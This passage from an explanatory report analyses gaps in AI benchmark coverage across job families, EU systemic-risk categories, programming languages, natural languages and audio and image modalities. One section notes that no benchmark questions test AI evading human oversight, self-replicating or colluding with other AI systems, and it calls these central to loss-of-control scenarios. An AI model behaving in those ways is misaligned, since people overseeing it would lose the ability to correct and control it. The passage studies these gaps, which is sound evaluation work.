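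Wang and colleagues found that tasks within the covered families were heavily concentrated in the computer and mathematical family, mostly as programming, although that family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, even though a language model classified most of the work in these families as digital (88%, 71% and 70%, respectively). Management's small share is more striking than law's because law employs relatively few people and management is one of the most economically valuable families.

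Among the 41 work activities, the benchmark tasks were concentrated on getting information and working with computers. These two account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by how important the activity is to their job. The average for an activity is 2.4%, so these two are about as important as average, but benchmarks test them far more. Benchmarks test very little of the activities that involve other people, such as advising or negotiating, although these are part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to benchmark makers favouring tasks that are easy to state in words and check automatically.

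### When to stop sampling

Labelling every task would have been expensive, so Wang and colleagues sampled the larger benchmarks and labelled 10,288 tasks in all. Their rule was to draw five tasks at a time and stop once coverage grew more slowly than a threshold of 0.1. If the threshold is in percentage points, sampling stops at the first batch that adds no new category, because one new activity out of 41 raises coverage by 2.4 points. They apparently also set a minimum, since they drew exactly 300 tasks from 22 of the 25 sampled benchmarks.

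To test the rule, they shuffled the tasks in each sample 500 times and applied it to each new order. It stopped after an average of 14 tasks on WebShop and 90 on SWE-bench, and the order made little difference. They also used Chao1, a method from ecology that infers the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice, to estimate how complete the samples were when the rule stopped. For SWE-bench, the estimates were 80% for domains and 70% for skills, so the rule can stop while a fair number of categories are still missing.

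The shuffling used only tasks already in the sample, so it could not show what the remaining tasks would have added. A category that makes up one task in 1,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a random sample of 300. The rule is therefore a way to learn what a benchmark mainly tests with little labelling, but it is weak evidence that a category is empty. An auditor could search the unlabelled tasks for relevant keywords before reporting a gap.

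### Errors in the labels

Wang and colleagues describe two manual checks. In the main text, two annotators examined 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In an appendix, three graduate students examined 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. The students graded labels the model had already proposed, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch. Many disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

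Agreement of about 90% is enough to show that programming dominates, but it leaves the shares of the smallest categories uncertain. The shares for management and law are percentages of 19,179 examples, nearly twice the number of labelled tasks, so they probably count a task once for each domain it was given. In that case, law has about 58 labels. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, all 58 could be mistakes, since they would make up only 3% of the errors. The labelling could also have missed some legal tasks.

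People also disagree about what a benchmark tests. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), two authors independently described one task from each of three benchmarks, filling in four fields per task. They agreed fully on 7 of the 12 fields. The paper distinguishes an evaluation gap, where a benchmark doesn't check something its task requires, from a scope boundary, where the omitted requirement is outside what the benchmark was meant to measure. An audit that only counts categories records both as missing.

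The result also depends on which benchmarks an auditor includes and how finely they are mapped. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, used the same 41 O\*NET activities to classify 452 public benchmarks and found none that tested physical or managerial activities. Hudson started from benchmarks with publicly reported scores and classified each as a whole by what it primarily measures. Wang and colleagues labelled individual tasks with every activity involved, so a benchmark gets credit even for skills it tests incidentally. They also deliberately added two benchmarks of physical work. Both audits found managerial work neglected, but an activity with no tests in one audit can count as covered in the other.

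### From one item to adequate depth

Under the usual definition, a benchmark covers a category if at least one item is labeled with it, so a single wrong label can make a category count as covered. Some audits require more items. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) counts an activity as covered only if at least three questions concern it. By this standard, its benchmark covers only one of the 11 activities relevant to survey researchers. Procurement clerks would look thoroughly tested if judged by their total of 117 relevant questions, but only one of their ten activities reaches the threshold.

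Another option is to grade how directly a benchmark tests each aspect of performance. *AgentAtlas* (2026) scored 15 agent benchmarks on six aspects, giving 0 if an aspect was absent, 1 if the tasks may require it but the benchmark does not score it separately, and 2 if the benchmark scores it directly. A yes-or-no audit would have to count every 1 as either covered or missing. Nine of the 15 benchmarks directly scored tool use, but only one did so for memory and none for efficiency.

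Even several items may provide little evidence if they are faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looked for defects in tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, and in 91 of 200 tasks from the astronomy benchmark AstroVisBench, but in only 5 of 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because these rates differ so much, counting only sound items could greatly change how categories rank by depth.

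Items in a category can also be too easy to show where a system fails. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by counting the distinct steps in an agent's recorded attempt. Opening a particular menu on a dictionary website is a level 1 task, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is level 14. Outside computing, business and office work, few recorded tasks went above level 6. A domain with only short tasks counts as covered, but its score provides little evidence of whether an agent can complete a long assignment there.

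### Risks listed by the EU

Auditors can use the same method with a list of dangers instead of a list of jobs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet obligations under the AI Act, names 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that matter for systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions into these 22 categories, and a question could belong to several.

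Prandi and colleagues examined six benchmarks. MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam contain exam questions and reasoning problems, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and BBQ tests social stereotypes. Five appeared in the public documents of major AI developers, and they added Humanity's Last Exam as a newer test. They excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety.

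| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

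The three capabilities that no questions tested are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. No questions tested for two tendencies, collusion and conflict with other AI systems, either.

Prandi and colleagues compared three models with experts on 597 questions, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign the labels. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. A random sample of 597 questions would contain few or no examples of the rarest categories, so these figures mainly describe accuracy on the common ones. The zeros are still plausible, because exam questions and stereotype tests seldom involve a model copying itself or hiding from a monitor.

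The audit's large counts are less reliable than its counts of zero. It counted 9,502 questions as tests of multimodal processing, but most were text-only questions that described something visual, such as a geometry diagram. It also counted most factual questions in MMLU as tests of hallucination, although a wrong answer may reflect missing knowledge. The audit lists 115,700 MMLU questions, but the scored part of MMLU has only 14,042, so the audit's total must include practice or training material that does not contribute to published scores.

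The audit does not rule out that tests for loss of control existed in 2025, because it covered no agent benchmarks, and a multiple-choice question is a poor test of whether a system can copy itself to another computer. The coding benchmarks it excluded might also have had some bearing on automated AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo. The data support their narrower conclusion that the benchmarks developers most often cite in public cannot by themselves show that a developer has assessed the risks in the Code.

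A later project shows that relevant public tests can be found. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and used them to test 18 models. They linked each benchmark to specific harms, and each harm to one of the four systemic risks in the Code: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Readers can trace a score back to its benchmarks and change the links if they disagree with them.

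The project also adds variety within each category. A language model or template rewords each item, and a language model places it in a realistic work setting with documents and a conversation history. A human reviewer judged that 83% of 96 sampled variants tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of the manipulation variants did. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the dashboard can average all the variants or take each item's lowest score. Using the lowest scores reduces the models' results by 14 to 37 points. As with worst-cell scores, part of that drop is due to chance.

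Emmerson and colleagues say that their coverage is uneven. Two language models graded 12,039 responses, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control, though this count excludes items with fixed answers. The project's four risks are much broader than the 13 capabilities in the earlier audit, so a score for loss of control can be based on tests of deception without any test of self-replication. It does not show that the three empty categories now have adequate tests. Of 21 surveyed people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

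### Programming languages in code benchmarks

Programming is the best-tested kind of work, but its benchmarks are concentrated too, mostly in Python. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 in *Position*. Python appeared in 409, Java in 229 and C++ in 160, and many benchmarks used more than one language. The paper gives Python's share as 71.5%, which is 409 divided by 572, a total that still appears in parts of the paper and probably comes from an earlier version of the survey. If the count of 409 applies to all 672 benchmarks, the share is 60.9%.

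The benchmarks also concentrate on a few kinds of task. Writing new code is tested by 235 of them, or 35%, while 85 test reasoning about code. About two thirds of all the benchmarks deal with single functions and 21.5% with whole projects. That balance is changing, as the number of new benchmarks for whole projects rose from 35 in 2024 to more than 90 in 2025. More than 50 benchmarks for the programming language Rust also appeared in those two years.

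People assigned the labels in this audit, with agreement (kappa) between 0.76 and 0.92. The audit counts benchmarks rather than items, so a set of 100 problems weighs as much as a set of 10,000. The benchmarks are also not independent. 18% of them served as data sources for others, and at least 15 drew on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, so the number of Python benchmarks overstates how thoroughly Python is tested.

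More importantly, the survey does not compare the benchmarks with the languages programmers use or the requests AI systems receive. If 60% of those requests involved Python, a 60.9% share of Python in the benchmarks would be about right for predicting typical performance. The survey therefore shows that the benchmarks concentrate on Python, but not whether this biases code scores.

### Employment and other targets

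Wang and colleagues used employment in the United States as their target, but other targets are possible. They also weighted each job family by total pay, which makes management count for more. US employment does not represent work elsewhere, and it leaves out homework, hobbies and personal advice. It also includes much physical work that a software agent cannot do. Their two benchmarks of physical work represent it poorly, and the researchers advise caution about the results for those fields. For an agent without a body, a better target would be each job family's employment multiplied by the share of its work that is digital.

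*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks in 35 occupations, chosen partly by what workers want to hand over to AI. Li, Feng and colleagues used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they would like an AI system to take them on. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked these by total wages, and removed duties that could not be turned into digital tasks with checkable results.

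What a benchmark targets can affect which tasks it includes within an occupation, as well as which occupations it covers. One GDPval task for reporters is to produce an edited article from a prepared packet of sources. Reporters in the survey most wanted help checking facts across sources, so in JobBench the agent has to compare water-quality data, official guidance and health surveillance records from several years. An audit by occupation would count both tasks as coverage of reporters.

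A stronger objection to this approach is that skills may transfer between domains. Wang and colleagues note that agents can use software to do many kinds of work, so better programming could improve performance in other domains. If a system's accuracy in management could be predicted perfectly from its accuracy in programming, a suite could omit management tasks without losing information about management accuracy. Testing for this requires systems' scores, and an audit only counts items.

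Results from JobBench suggest that a model's computing score is an imperfect guide to its performance in other fields. With their developers' own agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on computing tasks (39.2 and 39.4) but differed on management tasks (38.8 and 30.5). On arts tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 64.2, well above its computing score. Management scores were below computing scores in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and agent software that Li and colleagues tested. These comparisons are rough, since the main set has only 65 tasks across all fields and the management tasks may be harder. A small number of tasks in each neglected field would show how well computing scores predict performance there.

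## Which languages and modalities benchmarks test

Benchmarks exist for many languages, but most of those languages have tests for only a few kinds of task. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Microsoft Research India, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks. Because many benchmarks reuse the same datasets, it split the 51 into 242 distinct datasets and counted dataset-language pairs, so a reading test in ten languages counts as one dataset and ten pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 extracted each dataset's languages, tasks and origin from its paper, and reviewers checked the results against the original documents.

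The datasets include 219 languages, which the auditors sorted into six classes by how much data each language has. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 task types, while the 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have tests for one to three. In the lowest class, translation accounts for 29% of the pairs and sentiment or other classification for 25%, while coding, safety and following instructions account for 1% each. A good score in one of these languages may therefore mean only that a model can translate short passages or tell positive reviews from negative ones.

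Coverage also varies by region. The datasets include 62 languages from sub-Saharan Africa, 45 from Europe and 43 from South Asia, but only 14 from the Americas and two from Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400 languages.

### Which of the audit's figures are reliable

The audit's headline figures for the share of languages found in only one dataset, 36% in some places and 37% in another, conflict with its own count of 48 of 219, which is 22%. The 36% may be the share found in only one *benchmark*, as the abstract words it, since a benchmark can contain several datasets. The paper describes a public dashboard with a lookup for each language, which should allow a recount. Until then, the safe conclusion is that at least a fifth of the languages appear in only one dataset.

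The audit's total of roughly 25 dataset-language pairs for safety testing must be too low. Safety makes up 7% of the 360 pairs for the ten best-resourced languages, which is already about 25, and 9% of the pairs in the next class down. The finding that low-resource languages have almost no safety tests still holds, since safety makes up only 1% of the 178 pairs in the lowest class, or about two pairs.

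The choice of benchmarks affects the regional figures more than the main result. Fifteen of the 51 benchmarks cover only Indian languages, which raises South Asia's share. Some omitted benchmarks would add a task or two for particular languages, but it would take a great many of them to close a gap between two task types and fourteen.

The suites advertised as covering the most languages test many of them on only one task or on a few items per task. *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 benchmarks covering more than 1,500 languages, but that total comes from a single test, in which models classify Bible verses in 1,507 languages. Its knowledge tests cover at most 42 languages and its summarisation test covers 44. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) tracks models in up to 200 languages, but its automatic runs use ten items for each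 combination of model, task and language. Single scores from so few items are very noisy. Averages over many models are steadier, but they are little help to a user choosing a model for one task in one language.

Benchmarks for specialised subjects cover even fewer languages. *InclusionMed* (2026) counted 388 medical benchmarks, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. English appeared in 88% of them, Chinese in about 18% and Spanish in about 4%.

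### Translated, adapted and locally written tests

In the Microsoft audit, 56% of dataset-language pairs were translated from English, 36% were originally written in the language and 8% were partially adapted. When each dataset is counted once, 35% are translated and 53% are original. The shares differ because a translated dataset covers, on average, more than twice as many languages as an original one.

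The second way of counting agrees with a much larger survey. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with text benchmarks in languages other than English, and 61.4% used no translation. English was still the most common language in the collection, although the survey left out English-only benchmarks. About two thirds of the papers tested only tasks such as classification, but in the chatbot logs the survey examined, writing made up 30–45% of users' requests in each of six languages. The logs came from two sites used largely for research, so they may not represent users in general.

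Wu and colleagues also compared benchmark rankings of 30 models with rankings by visitors to Chatbot Arena. In Chinese, the rank correlation was 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for a human translation. It was 0.68 for CMMLU, a similar test made from real Chinese exam questions.

This is the most cited evidence for writing tests locally, but it is fairly weak. With only 30 models, the 95% range is about 0.4 to 0.8 for the 0.68 figure and about 0.15 to 0.7 for the 0.49 figure. The comparison covers one language, and CMMLU differs from MMLU in its questions as well as its origin. Two translated tests, ARC for science (0.82) and MGSM for mathematics (0.86), also matched human judgments better than CMMLU did. A test's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether it was translated.

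In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) set up a more controlled comparison. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions about locally relevant topics on popular Wikipedia pages, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden. Professional translators translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and all the other questions into English. Hupkes and Bogoychev also made the same translations with Google Translate, to compare human and machine translation. The results below are for 11 models from around 2024 on half of the questions.

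| Comparison | Largest change in one model's score in one language | Rank correlation of models | Rank correlation of languages by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local questions and questions translated from English | 22 points | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Human and machine translations | 22 points | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Translated questions were therefore good enough for choosing the best model overall, but not for deciding which languages needed work. With 250 questions in each set and a score of about 34%, the difference between two sets has a standard error of about 4 points. A change of 22 points is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller changes could be.

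The local questions and the English ones cover different topics, so differences in difficulty also affect the comparison. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on local questions, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions.

Asking the same local question in two languages avoids this problem. The three best models scored 3 to 6 points higher in the local language than in English. Of the questions they answered correctly in at least one language, even the most consistent models answered only 46% correctly in both. A model can often use knowledge in one language but not in another, so an English score cannot replace scores in other languages.

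The two versions also help to show whether models do badly because the questions are hard or because the models' language skills are weak. The Bengali questions were the 26th easiest of 31 sets when asked in Bengali but the fourth easiest when asked in English, which suggests that the models had trouble with Bengali rather than with the topics.

Adapting a benchmark is a compromise between translating it and writing a new one locally. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek et al., 2025) describes a Slovenian test of implied meaning whose makers replaced foreign references and rewrote some examples completely. The paper also cites an analysis of MMLU in which 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Translating the questions without adapting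 them keeps that slant in every language. One remedy is to label the culturally sensitive questions and score them separately, as in Global MMLU.

Questions written locally can still be flawed. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) audited MILU, a test in Indian languages built from questions that already existed online, and found enough problems to release a corrected edition. The paper recommends auditing a benchmark before translating it into more languages.

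### Translation errors and weak graders

Translated text often keeps English word order, idioms or assumptions, and a mistranslation can leave a question with no correct answer. In MultiLoKo, every model scored lower on average with machine translations than with human ones, with drops of 2% to 34% relative to its score on human translations. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, however, machine translation tended to raise scores. A developer who relied on machine translations could therefore spend effort improving a model in a language where the low scores came mainly from flaws in the test.

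Automatic grading adds errors. Exact matching, for example, works badly in languages where words change form. If the stored answer is "Helsinki" and a model replies in Finnish with "Helsingissä", meaning "in Helsinki", an exact-match grader marks it wrong. If the grader rejects a tenth of the correct answers in one language and none in another, a model that is right 80% of the time in both will score 72% in the first and 80% in the second.

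Such errors can be much larger, even in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on MultiLoKo's English questions because the grading program could not read the format of its answers. Hupkes and Bogoychev noticed the problem and left the model out of their analysis of knowledge transfer. If none of the evaluators could read the language being tested, they might mistake a similar failure for a lack of knowledge.

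Common measures of translation quality have a related problem, because they compare pieces of words, and programs split some languages into coarser pieces than others. Pomerenke and colleagues chose a measure that splits text with a tool trained equally on all the languages in their translation data. They also report separate scores for translation from each language and into it. The scores for translation from each language are easier to compare, because the outputs are always in the same set of languages.

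Many evaluators now use a language model as the grader, which accepts more varied wording. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite several studies in which such graders agreed poorly with people in low-resource languages and on culturally specific questions. So the languages with the fewest tests also tend to have the least reliable graders. Native speakers need to check a sample of the grades in each language.

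### Leakage through translated copies

A test leaks when its items end up in a model's training data, and a leak in one language can affect results in others. A model that has memorised an English problem and its answer may do better on the same problem in Thai, even if it has never seen the Thai version. In that case, searching the training data for the Thai text would not reveal the leak. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on an English test improved on its translations.

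They tested seven models for leakage with two methods. The first, STAMP, compares a model's performance on the original items and on nine paraphrased versions, since memorisation should help mainly with the original wording. A statistical test then checks whether the difference is significant for each model and language.

| Dataset | Year released | Share of model-language pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
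| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 2019 | 67.9% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2022 | 45.5% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics, African languages) | 2024 | 21.0% |
| Global MMLU (exam questions) | 2024 | 1.7% |
| INCLUDE (exam questions) | 2024 | 1.0% |
| MILU (exam questions, Indian languages) | 2024 | 0.0% |

The significance threshold was 5%, so about 5% of pairs could be flagged by chance even with no leakage. The bottom three rates are below that level and provide no evidence of leakage, while the top three are far above it. AfriMGSM came out in 2024, but its problems are translated from the same 2021 English source as MGSM's, so the age of the source may matter more than the age of the translation.

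The second method asks a model to pick the original item from among altered copies, with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. It also showed the strongest signs of leakage in PAWS-X and MGSM, but its results were sensitive to irrelevant details. When the researchers showed models the same 100 English problems under two different dataset names, recognition rates changed by 9.7 points on average and by 23 points for one model.

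Both methods also rely on a language model to write the alternative versions. In low-resource languages, the altered copies were sometimes so close to the original that no model could have told them apart. Recognition was higher in English than in other languages on all five tests that allowed the comparison, but the gap may partly reflect how well the method works in each language. Earlier studies using other methods flagged all seven models they tested on the translation set FLORES, whereas STAMP flagged 1.2% of pairs. No single method is enough to rule out leakage in a multilingual test.

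### Comparable items or local ones

Translated items make scores easier to compare across languages. If every language has the same questions, a lower score in Amharic than in French cannot come from harder subject matter, although it can still come from a poor translation. A shared set also makes languages easier to add, and in MultiLoKo it ranked models in the same order as local questions did.

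Local items can help because people in different places need different things. A translated exam can show whether a model reasons in Amharic, but not whether it knows how to register a business in Addis Ababa. Local writers can also choose the tasks. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes an evaluation driven by communities in India that covers 11 languages. But when two languages have different questions, their scores are no longer directly comparable, because one set may be easier.

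A suite needs both translated and locally written items to compare languages and measure whether a system is useful in each. A sensible plan is to use a shared core that professional translators have checked and a local set for each language. Translating the local sets into English, as in MultiLoKo, helps show whether a low score comes from the questions or the language. Evaluators should report the shared and local scores separately, because combining them would obscure both results.

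Governments and companies took up the subject at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. One of the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", calls for AI systems to be effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". It doesn't specify which languages to test, a minimum number of test items or any rule about translation, so a developer could claim to meet it with a machine-translated exam. *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all*, a commentary on the summit, warns that the commitments could become a box-checking exercise without more organisations, research and funding behind them.

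Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. They found that developers reported no multilingual benchmark results for eight of them, leakage tests for only three, and safety results in more than one language for four. Many of these releases came before the summit, so the figures provide a baseline for judging later progress but don't measure whether developers have kept the commitment.

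### Abilities and harms in audio and image tests

The Microsoft audit's list of benchmarks has no task category for speech or images. Suites modelled on HELM come closest to mapping coverage of those modalities. *AHELM* (2025), the version for models that accept audio, combines 14 existing datasets with two new ones and sorts them under ten aspects. VHELM is a similar, earlier suite for models that accept images.

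Six of AHELM's aspects are mainly abilities: perceiving sounds, knowledge, reasoning, detecting emotion, handling several languages and coping with noise. The other four concern harm:

- **Bias** tests whether a model guesses a speaker's job or status from a male or female voice.
- **Fairness** tests whether transcription is equally accurate for men and women.
- **Toxicity** tests whether a model can recognise offensive speech.
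- **Safety** tests whether a model refuses harmful spoken requests.

These tests are narrower than their names suggest. The fairness test does not compare speakers by ethnicity or age, although AHELM gives both as examples when it describes fairness. The multilingual tests cover transcription in 14 languages and translation into English from two. The toxicity test covers 29 languages, but a model that correctly labels a Swahili recording as offensive might still give dangerous advice when asked in Swahili.

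Scores in different languages are also hard to compare in AHELM. On average, models recognised toxic speech with 95.6% accuracy in French but only 57.9% in English. Systems that first transcribed the speech and then passed the text to a language model showed a similar pattern. The models are unlikely to have understood English worst. AHELM suggests that the English recordings were harder or more carefully chosen, or that standards of offensiveness differ between cultures.

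Image tests have many more items, most of which test abilities. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 widely used image benchmarks, containing 23,250 items in total, and sorted them into seven groups: science and mathematics, expert knowledge, visual logic, perception, diagrams and printed text, spatial understanding, and medicine. No group covers harmful content, social bias or different languages.

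Faulty and outdated items reduce the depth of this coverage. In tests of 12 models, average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. There were 695 items that no model ever solved, and human reviewers found defects in 27.8% of them, such as a wrong stored answer or a question with several valid answers.

### The same question as text, image and speech

An evaluator can test whether a model handles one modality worse than another by asking the same question in different modalities. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 10,220 multiple-choice items, each with its content available as text, as audio, and as an image or video. A question might show a picture of a barking dog and offer four sounds, or play the bark and offer four written labels. Using one modality for the question and another for the options gives six versions of each item, or 61,320 questions in all.

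The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did substantially worse when audio replaced text. Its answers were also less consistent for visual questions than for written ones. On spatial and temporal reasoning, its accuracy was below 60% across the six versions. Newer models may well do better, but a suite that tests these skills only in text cannot measure improvement in audio or visual tasks.

This check works only if the versions contain the same information. A written sentence and a clear recording of someone reading it come close. Some XModBench items are less well matched. Its music questions represent a genre with an album cover in the visual version and a short clip in the audio version, but a cover may not show whether an album is jazz or blues. A difference in scores between the two versions may therefore come from the cover rather than the model's visual ability.

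*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) measured how much lower models score when they must recognise a subject from its picture. The researchers rewrote 1,806 questions about the subject of an image to name the subject in words. Nearly every model's score rose by 10 to 20 points, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The rewriting also removed the scoring criterion that gave credit for identifying the subject, so the two versions were not graded in exactly the same way.

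As with translation, changing the modality in this experiment altered the models' scores much more than their ranking. The text version would therefore have been enough for a buyer comparing models, but not for someone deciding whether to let users send photographs.

### Removing the image or the audio

A benchmark question may include an image that isn't needed to answer it. The simplest way to check is to remove the image and ask the question again. The results vary widely between benchmarks.

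| Test | Points lost without the image |
|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents), average over five models | 77 |
| KMMMU (Korean questions from many disciplines), Gemini 3 Flash | 25 |
| GroupToM-Bench (social situations in groups), GPT-4o | 2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases), average over five models | 1 |

The figures for DocVQA and MedXpertQA-MM come from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which describes its analysis as exploratory. *KMMMU* (2026) shows that a locally written test can depend heavily on its images. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) attributes the models' small loss without images to their inability to use what they see. But people lost only 4 points without the images, so the transcripts must contain most of what anybody needs.

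Even in well-known tests, models can often answer questions about images without seeing them. Yuan and colleagues gave five small models the 23,250 items in their collection without the images, with eight attempts per item. They removed the 9,465 items (40.7%) on which average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. They also removed items that were too easy or defective, which left 7,262. Models scored about 20% lower on these than on the full collection, but their ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.98).

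In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the same check on four leading models, using four image and two video benchmarks. Without the pictures or video, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to the X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared it with on the held-out questions, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

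Retained accuracy overstates how much a model can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 80% on a four-option test with images and 60% without them, it retains 75% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 25%, and above that level the model retains 35 of 55 points, or 64%.

Counting a question as faulty if *any* model answers it correctly without the image overstates the number of faulty questions even more. By that rule, 46% of 4,751 questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* needed no image. But five independent guesses at a four-option question include at least one correct answer 76% of the time. Averaging repeated attempts, as in MMGist, is better.

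Asadi and colleagues found that models did markedly worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. Without that instruction, the models often described an imaginary picture and reasoned from it. An evaluator who tells models to guess may therefore miss items that models can answer without the image.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) looks for flaws in multimodal benchmarks by showing models the answer options under four conditions: with the image and question, the image alone, the question alone, and neither. If a model does well with neither, it can find the answer from the options alone. If it does well with the question alone, the image is unnecessary. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) applies similar checks to a Polish image test, removing the image in one run and the question in another.

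The equivalent for speech is to replace the recording with a transcript, which removes tone, pauses and background sounds. The three systems in AHELM that transcribe the audio and then answer from the text ranked second to fourth at detecting emotion. They were the best on MELD, which uses lines from the TV series *Friends*, but finished in the lower half on MUStARD, a test of sarcasm. MUStARD depends much more on how people speak. The emotions in MELD are mostly apparent from the words, so a high score on it is little evidence that a model can hear anger or sadness in a voice.

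An item that fails a removal check can still be a useful test of medical or social knowledge, but it does not count as coverage of images or speech.

### Combinations of language, modality and use

A suite that covers languages and modalities separately, as HELM aimed to do with tasks and languages, can leave most combinations empty. For example, a developer who plans to test 20 languages, four modalities and six uses, including safety, has 480 combinations to fill. Testing all six uses in all four modalities in English fills 24, and adding question answering in text and speech in the other 19 languages fills another 38. The developer could then truthfully report covering every language, modality and use, even though only 62 combinations, or 13%, contain any items and none of those tests safety in a language other than English.

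AHELM's datasets list 31 languages, and the suite covers ten aspects, which makes 310 language-aspect cells. Languages other than English appear under only two aspects, with 13 under multilinguality and 28 under toxicity. If the other eight aspects use only English, the suite fills 51 cells, or about 16%. Some languages, such as Zulu, appear under transcription but not toxicity. Swahili appears under toxicity but not transcription, so when a model fails to recognise an offensive remark in Swahili, AHELM's results can't show whether it got the words wrong or failed to identify them as offensive.

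Image benchmarks are similarly limited. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) found one with 199 languages, but most had between 4 and 30, largely well-resourced ones. For speech, AHELM's transcription test uses only seven of the 102 languages in FLEURS, a collection of recordings of the same sentences in each language. These recordings could help test whether a model recognizes speech in a language correctly, but testing safety would require new recordings of harmful requests and graders who understand the replies.

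The developer in the example could fill the cells more evenly by rotating the modality. Each language would have one test for each use, but the safety test might be in speech for Swahili, in text for Bengali and as an image for Polish. With a suitable rotation, 120 cells, a quarter of the grid, can cover every pairing of language with use, language with modality, and use with modality. The section on budgets discusses when the remaining cells are worth their cost.

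Even that plan can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. A model might refuse a dangerous request in written Swahili and in spoken English because it interprets both correctly. If it misinterprets the same request in spoken Swahili, it may not detect the danger and may give a harmful answer. Only a test in spoken Swahili would reveal this before release. A user might report it afterwards, but incident records are also skewed towards English.

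## Using incident reports to find missing tests

An incident report is a record of harm, a near miss or a demonstrated failure involving a deployed AI system. Incidents can expose kinds of failure that a coverage audit would miss, because an audit can find gaps only in categories that somebody has already listed. This is especially useful for safety tests. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks their makers had defined in advance, such as toxic language. Only 72 state which risks they leave out.

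### Where incident records come from

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from deployed AI systems. Anyone can submit one, and by the end of July 2026 the editors had issued 1,618 incident numbers. AIAAIC is a similar repository that also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. People review the entries in both.

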